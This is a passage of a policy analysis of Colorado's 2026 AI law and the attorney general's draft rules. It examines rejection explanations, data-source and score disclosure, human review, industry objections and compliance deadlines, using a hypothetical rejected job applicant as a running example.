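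The rejected dispatcher might have learned from the letter that the tool ranked her 312th because of her recent employment history and a gap between jobs. That is much more useful than a letter that mentions only an automated ranking. But she might not have learned that the tool had wrongly recorded the end of her last job as 2021. Under the draft, "credit score and length of employment" was a specific enough explanation in another case, so a company could probably name the kind of information that hurt her without giving the details.

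The draft also had an exception that could leave some applicants without reasons for their rejection. An employer required to send a notice under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act could send that notice instead of Colorado's explanation, as long as it added details about the system and the applicant's rights. In the draft's example, an employer uses a tool that draws on outside consumer reports to choose ten of 87 applicants for interviews, and sends the federal notice to the other 77.

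That notice includes the name of the company that supplied the report and instructions for disputing it, but federal law does not generally require an employer to explain why it rejected the applicant. If the freight company's tool had used a background report, the dispatcher might have learned less about the company's decision. Lenders could use a similar exception, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires their notices to include specific reasons.

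The rule on principal reasons is also open to legal challenge. The office can argue that nobody can describe a ranking tool's role in a decision without explaining what produced the rank. A company could answer that the legislature chose to leave the old law's words "principal reasons" out of the new one, and that an agency may clarify existing duties but may not add new ones. Both arguments are plausible. Staney describes the adopted disclosure as one that explains the tool's role, so it is unclear whether the office kept the rule in full.

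In Contestability's comment *Making review rights usable*, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that people should be given reasons because a right to human review is not useful unless they can identify the grounds for a decision and investigate what may be wrong. Without knowing about the mistake, the dispatcher could ask for a review but could not tell the reviewer to check the date.

### Naming the sources of data

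The statute requires a company to disclose, on request, the "types, categories, and sources" of the personal data its system used. The August draft required the company to name each source. If it bought data from a broker, it had to name both the broker and the original source, such as a court or a former employer. According to Crenshaw, the October draft kept this requirement in Rule 7.6 and presumed that a company knows where its vendors get their data.

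He argued that the statute would not mention categories if it also required companies to name every source. That reading is weak, because the two words refer to different things in the list. "Eviction history" is a category of data, and the county court that supplied it is a source. He had a better practical objection, that a lender making thousands of decisions a week may not know which of a broker's many suppliers provided a particular fact, and that a detailed list could help people commit fraud.

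The rule would help a renter more than the dispatcher, whose data came from her own résumé. A landlord might turn down a renter because a screening company bought a false eviction record from a broker. The renter may not know where to look if the landlord discloses only "public records", but if the landlord names the broker and the court, she can try to correct the record before the next landlord sees it.

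As a compromise, Crenshaw proposed that companies name only the source that gave them the data directly. The renter would learn the screening company's name and could then ask that company where it got the record. This would take her longer, but the landlord would not have to investigate companies it had never dealt with.

The October draft also gave companies 15 days to list every third party that held relevant data the companies did not hold themselves. Crenshaw asked for 45 days and again asked that companies have to identify only the direct source.

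### Access to the score

The August draft also gave people a right to see all the personal data used in the decision, including the final score or rank. Crenshaw objected to the same requirement in Rule 8.3 of the October draft. He wanted companies to disclose the categories of data behind a score but not the score itself, because competitors or fraudsters could use scores to work out how a model operates.

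The size of this risk depends on the model. Suppose a lender's scorecard starts everyone at the same number and adds or subtracts fixed points for 20 facts about the applicant. Anyone who collected the scores and data of 21 suitably different applicants could calculate the whole scorecard, because they would have 21 equations for 21 unknown numbers. A complicated machine-learning model would take far more data to imitate, and one person's score would reveal little about it. Federal law already requires lenders to disclose a credit score that they used in refusing a loan.

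The August draft did not require companies to reveal trade secrets in the letter, though they had to tell the person if they withheld information. A vendor that could show its scores were trade secrets might have kept them out of the letter even without the change Crenshaw wanted.

For the dispatcher, the input data matters more than the rank. The August draft entitled her to every input about her, so she would see "2021" and recognize the mistake. She could also have cited the draft against an employer that claimed job applicants could correct their data but had no right to see it. Crenshaw objected to disclosing outputs, so she might still see the date if he got his way. But her rank would help her decide whether to continue. If she had ranked 41st, correcting the date would almost certainly have put her résumé in front of the recruiter. At 312th, correcting the date would not be enough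 unless the tool had made other mistakes too.

### What the human reviewer has to do

Crenshaw wrote that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, and that Rule 8.7 in the October draft demanded more. He left out the statute's requirements that the reviewer consider relevant primary evidence and not default to the system's output, but the rules do add many details.

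Under the August draft, the reviewer had to be, where feasible, someone other than the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. Managers could not steer the reviewer toward a particular result. The company had to keep a record of who did the review and when, what evidence was available, and why the reviewer upheld or changed the decision. The applicant could explain her objection and send evidence, and the company had to answer with reasons specific to her case.

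The adopted rules set deadlines that the statute lacks. Staney reports that a company must confirm a request within ten days and finish the review within 45, and that AI "may not assist" in the review. The August draft also contained that phrase, but it was hard to reconcile with another passage that allowed a review to consist of repairing the software and rerunning the decision.

The dispatcher could first ask the company to correct the date. Under the August draft, the company then had to repeat the decision with the corrected data and send her the result, which the statute alone does not require. The penalty for her gap in employment could still keep her out of the top 40.

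The dispatcher would then need a person to consider the gap, and the draft was less clear about that. It told the reviewer to decide what kind of review could change the result. If the tool had malfunctioned, the reviewer could fix it and repeat the process. If the tool had considered the wrong factors, the reviewer would probably look at new evidence from the applicant. The freight company could say that the tool worked as its vendor intended, while the dispatcher could say that a past illness was the wrong factor for choosing someone to schedule trucks.

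One example in the draft favors the company. A shop rejects a customer's application for a store credit card, and a reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the minimum. The reviewer does not have to examine the underlying evidence. An employer could cite this example to justify checking only the tool, not the résumé, although that would be hard to reconcile with the statute.

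Under the draft, the company could still refuse a review that was not commercially reasonable, but it had to prove this with specific evidence. The draft listed seven considerations, including the harm to the person, the cost of the review and the company's size. If all 360 people whose résumés nobody read asked for a review, the freight company might still meet that burden, but it could not simply assert that reviews were too expensive.

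The draft presumed that a review was commercially reasonable when someone faced a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". Its examples involved tenants whose landlord wouldn't renew their leases. The draft did not define a basic human need, and losing a single chance at a dispatcher's job would probably not qualify.

Another provision required a company to suspend the adverse outcome during the review "where possible". This could let a tenant stay in her apartment while the reviewer checked her rent payments. Suspending the dispatcher's rejection would help little, because the draft did not expressly require the freight company to keep the job open.

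### Whether the rules answer the "notice-only" charge

With rules like those in the August draft, the law would require companies to do more than disclose that they used a machine. The dispatcher could learn why she was rejected, see the wrong date, have the decision redone and get a reasoned answer from a person within 45 days. But most of these protections would depend on rules that a court could narrow or a later attorney general could rewrite, and an employer could avoid them by proving that its recruiter reviewed her application independently.

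The rules also cannot restore the duty to look for discrimination before anyone applies. The office came closest when it asked in its notice whether vendors should have to disclose any tests of their systems, with the results, or admit that they had done none. Its statement of purpose listed testing among the things vendors would disclose, but the August draft's section on vendors did not require it. Even an admission would not have made the vendor check how its tool treats people with gaps in employment, though it would have warned the freight company that nobody had checked and given a careful employer a reason to choose another product.

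### Whether the objections show that the law is unworkable

Supporters had praised the 2026 law in May as one that companies could follow. Two months later, before the attorney general's office had published any rules, the American Financial Services Association (AFSA, 2026) complained that the statute's "expansive scope and definitions" could cover routine lending processes that federal law already regulates. CCIA wrote that the law's broad wording created "significant operational uncertainties". Both groups objected to the statute itself, which weakens the claim that the legislature had produced a clear law.

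They are weaker evidence that companies can't comply. Trade groups can use a comment period to ask for whatever would help their members, and they have little to lose by asking for too much. AFSA's September comments describe a way for lenders to comply, by sending their existing federal notice with a separate Colorado disclosure. AFSA said lenders would still have to change their software, train staff and coordinate with other companies, and complained that they had too little time to do this.

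The employment law firm Seyfarth warned in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) that the draft rules create more operational work than the statutes suggest. In May, when Liz Peetz of Comcast called the disclosures manageable, the freight company could have sent every rejected applicant the same email. The August draft would have required the company to get each applicant's rank, and the reasons for it, from its vendor. Software could produce letters with these details cheaply once the vendor had built the feature, but vendors had little time to build it.

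So the law was easy to comply with partly because it did not require companies to tell people much. Many of the provisions the Chamber attacked in October, including named sources and individual scores, would give an applicant specific information. The supporters' claim is true of the statute they were describing, but it does not show that companies can easily provide the more useful explanations in the drafts.

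Detailed rules can also make compliance easier. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes the August draft as giving businesses more specific instructions. The draft included sample wording for letters about education, housing, lending, insurance and jobs. A property manager without a lawyer could adapt an example about a security deposit more easily than interpret the statute.

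### Six weeks to comply

In September, AFSA warned that companies might have two months or less to prepare once they knew what the rules required. They got about six weeks, from November 19 to January 1. Crenshaw had asked the office to wait at least 12 months after publishing the final rules before duties under them began, to phase the duties in, or to grant a grace period.

Byte Back points out that the statute's duties apply from January 1 whether or not the rules are ready. If the rules had been delayed, the freight company would have spent most of 2027 sending explanations without official guidance on what they had to contain. Crenshaw anticipated part of this problem and wanted the office, if it had no power to postpone the duties, to say so publicly and write a policy of lenient enforcement into the rules.

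The office had instead promised, in a letter accompanying the October draft, to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw complained that the office gave no definition or examples of these, so companies could not plan around the promise. A company can lose its 60 days to fix a problem if its violation is "knowing" or "repeated", so he also asked the office to define such violations as systemic or uncorrected ones. If an email fault stopped the freight company from sending one letter in March and another in June, the company should be able to find out in advance whether that counts as repeated.

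He also objected that the office had published no estimate of the rules' cost. According to the attorney general's website, anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the proposed rules appearing in the state register, which is a short time to read the draft and decide whether to ask. An estimate would have helped both sides, since the debate over the 2024 law had relied on cost figures with little evidence behind them.

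Even a precise promise from Weiser would have had limited value, because a successor replaces him on January 12, 11 days after the law takes effect. Colorado does not allow an attorney general to serve a third consecutive term, and *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) reported that Weiser was the Democratic candidate for governor in November. Companies have 30 days to send an explanation, so a letter about a decision on January 2 would not be due until February 1. The new attorney general will decide whether to pursue the first employers that fail to send one, and is free to abandon Weiser's promise.
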